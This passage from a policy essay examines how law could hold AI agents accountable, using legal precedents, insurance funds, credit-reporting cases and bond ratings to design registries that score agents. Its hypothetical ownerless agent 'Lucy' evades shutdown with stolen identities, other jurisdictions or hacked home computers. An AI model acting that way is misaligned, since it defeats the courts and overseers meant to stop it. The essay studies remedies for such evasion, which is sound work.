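Courts offer another way besides standing to reach an ownerless agent, because they can already act against property when they don't know who owns it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, give the example of *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, an 1828 case brought against the wine itself. The casks had no rights or duties, but the procedure let the court decide who could have the wine, and its ruling bound anyone with a claim to it. A court could similarly order a cryptocurrency exchange to freeze Lucy's money or a hosting company to hand over its server, but it could not seize money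 that only Lucy's secret key can move.

Legislators could also require companies that rent out computers to check who is paying, keep that person's details, and shut down an agent when a court orders it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Victims could sue a hosting company that ignored a court order, and it would have money to pay damages. But Lucy could pay with a stolen identity, move to a country without these rules, or run on somebody's hacked home computer. If hosts had to act on complaints without a court order, a rival could shut down an honest agent by filing false complaints.

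Compulsory insurance doesn't directly cover Lucy, because a system without an owner won't buy a policy. British motor insurers pay into a common fund, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund, financed by a levy on insured agents or on computing companies, could compensate victims of untraced agents. Honest operators would pay for harm they didn't cause, but the victims would get some money.

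In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation", which Hu and colleagues describe as a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Every action would therefore be traceable to a legal entity and its owners. Because the company could lose the resources it owned, such as computing power, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the AI systems inside it to organise themselves into a lasting entity that has coherent goals and responds to legal incentives.

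That would solve part of the identity problem, but an owner could put £100 into such a company, let it cause £30,000 of damage and then close it. Lawmakers would have to require enough capital or insurance to cover likely harm. Lucy would also remain outside the scheme unless hosting companies and payment services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

The most practical response to ownerless agents seems to be combining duties on hosting companies with a compensation fund. The duties would limit how long an agent can run, and the fund would pay victims whether or not the risk of a bad reputation deters the agent.

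### Errors in US credit reports

Credit reporting has the longest history of dealing with wrong records. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national bureaus. About 26% of them found and disputed an error that might matter, and the bureaus changed a report for 21%. The score changed for 13%, and for about 5% it rose enough that lenders would probably have offered better terms. Most errors were therefore harmless, but 5% of US borrowers is millions of people.

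Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone can dispute an entry in their credit report for free. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete or correct whatever it can't verify. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them which bureau supplied it. But in a follow-up with 121 people whose disputes the bureaus had not fully accepted, nearly 70% still thought at least some of the disputed information was wrong.

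People can also sue over errors, within limits. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which covered 8,185 people with the same kind of alert, the US Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses seek damages for the alert, because the others had not suffered a concrete harm. By that reasoning, an operator suing over an agent's wrong score might have to show that a customer had received it.

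The Act protects individuals, so a company that operates agents can't use it to correct its own file, though it may be able to sue for defamation. In 1976, the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a construction firm in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. In fact, a former employee had filed. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000, and the Supreme Court let the award stand in 1985. But suing is slow, and hardly worthwhile for an operator that has lost a few £60 orders.

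### Two European rulings on automated scores

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected a version of the argument that a score-keeper only publishes a number and its customers make the decisions. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

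The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. EU data protection law allows such decisions only under certain conditions and with safeguards, which can include human review and a right to contest the result. The court reasoned that otherwise neither company might have to explain itself, because the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. The ruling prevents one form of the displaced blame that Hu and colleagues describe.

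The second ruling, in February 2025, was about what a score-keeper must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result could help. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the secret against the customer's rights.

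Both rulings protect people, not companies. A self-employed buyer with one purchasing agent could probably rely on them if the agent's score counted as the buyer's personal data. A company operating a fleet could not rely on them, although a wrong score might cost it much more.

### Ratings that issuers paid for

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the most damaging errors in bond ratings were scores that were too high. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's depended on fees from the banks whose mortgage bonds they rated. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

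Payment by issuers was one cause, but the agencies' models also relied on a period of rising house prices. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake, though it would have had less reason to keep using a generous model.

Investors who lost money found it hard to sue, partly because US courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. The US government and a group of states reached settlements of $1.375 billion with Standard & Poor's in 2015 and about $864 million with Moody's in 2017. In Australia, a court found in 2012 that Standard & Poor's had been negligent in giving a triple-A rating to a complex product that local councils then bought. The councils had not paid for the rating, but they could recover their losses because the agency knew that investors like them would rely on it.

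| | Who paid the rater | Who could appeal | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit bureaus | Mostly lenders | The borrower | The borrower, after concrete harm |
| European credit scores | Businesses that used them | The person scored | The person scored |
| Mortgage bond ratings | The issuer | The issuer | Investors, at first with little success |

The rated party will appeal against a score that is too low, but has no reason to complain about one that is too high. Customers of an overrated purchasing agent would therefore need their own right to challenge its score.

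### A registry run by a company, a government or code

If operators pay a company to list and score their agents, the company has the same reason to give generous scores that bond-rating agencies had. Customers could pay instead, but a firm that buys bolts twice a year won't spend much on scores, and it can ask another subscriber for them. The company can set up an appeals desk and correct an entry in minutes, but its terms of service will probably limit the damages anyone can recover from it.

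A non-profit might be less tempted to favour paying members. In *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (2026), Chris Riley argues for registries of software known to be trustworthy, because filters can't catch everything harmful. He cites findings that 12% to 20% of the add-ons in repositories for the popular agent OpenClaw and similar tools were malicious. Riley has an interest in the idea, since he heads the Data Transfer Initiative, which runs such a registry for services that handle personal data. A non-profit also needs funding, and its most likely donors are companies that want a place on its list.

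A government registry can fund itself through taxes or a fixed fee, which weakens the link between payment and score. It can also compel operators to hand over logs. Courts may be able to overturn its decisions, but governments often limit claims for damages against themselves. An appeal is also of little use if it is decided by the same office that made the original decision, as under China's credit repair rules. A government could also favour its own country's operators, or lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to its work.

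When a registry is only code, there may be nobody to ask for a correction. ERC-8004 keeps even withdrawn ratings visible, so an operator can only post a reply and hope that scoring services take it into account. Ruan proposes sending disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court-like body whose members vote through software, but concedes that more work is needed to show when everyone would have reason to accept its rulings.

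Running a registry without a company doesn't always avoid liability. In 2023 a US court ordered Ooki DAO, a group that ran a trading platform by online voting, to pay more than $640,000 after it failed to answer a regulator's suit. The court treated the group as an association that could be sued. But if nobody can alter the program that runs a registry, an order to correct its entries has no effect. Someone harmed by a wrong entry would then have to seek a remedy from the scoring service that relied on it, which is usually an ordinary company.

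### The minimum for an answerable score-keeper

An operator can't contest a score without knowing what produced it. The score-keeper should therefore explain the score, including which reports lowered it, when they arrived and how much each counted. It may need to hide a complainant's name to prevent retaliation, but it should still describe the disputed order in enough detail for the operator to answer the complaint.

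Both the operator and anyone who relied on the score should be able to appeal, and someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the case. A 30-day limit like the one for credit bureaus is too long for an agent that handles hundreds of orders a month. A dispute about whether a payment took place might be settled in two days, and one about the strength of a bolt in two weeks. In the meantime, the score-keeper could mark the entry as disputed but keep it visible, because cheats would dispute every bad entry if that hid it.

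A correction has to reach everyone who received the wrong score, including other registries. Otherwise the purchasing agent could get its score corrected in one registry and keep losing work because others still have the wrong score.

Appeals reveal only the errors that somebody notices, so an outside auditor should also check a random sample of entries. If it checked 400 and found 20 wrong, it could estimate the error rate at about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The auditor should look for undeserved praise as well as false complaints, and publish what it finds.

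To stay independent of the agents it rates, the score-keeper could charge a small levy on every order instead of charging a fee to operators, who could take their business elsewhere. A levy of 0.1% would add 6p to a £60 order. The score-keeper should not own any of the agents it rates or sell their operators advice on how to score better.

Finally, the score-keeper should be liable for negligence and carry enough insurance to pay claims. If it records a fraud under the wrong key, or ignores clear proof of a mistake, it should compensate the operator or customer who loses money as a result. It should not have to pay every time a well-rated agent fails, because even an agent that gets 95% of its orders right will get one in twenty wrong.
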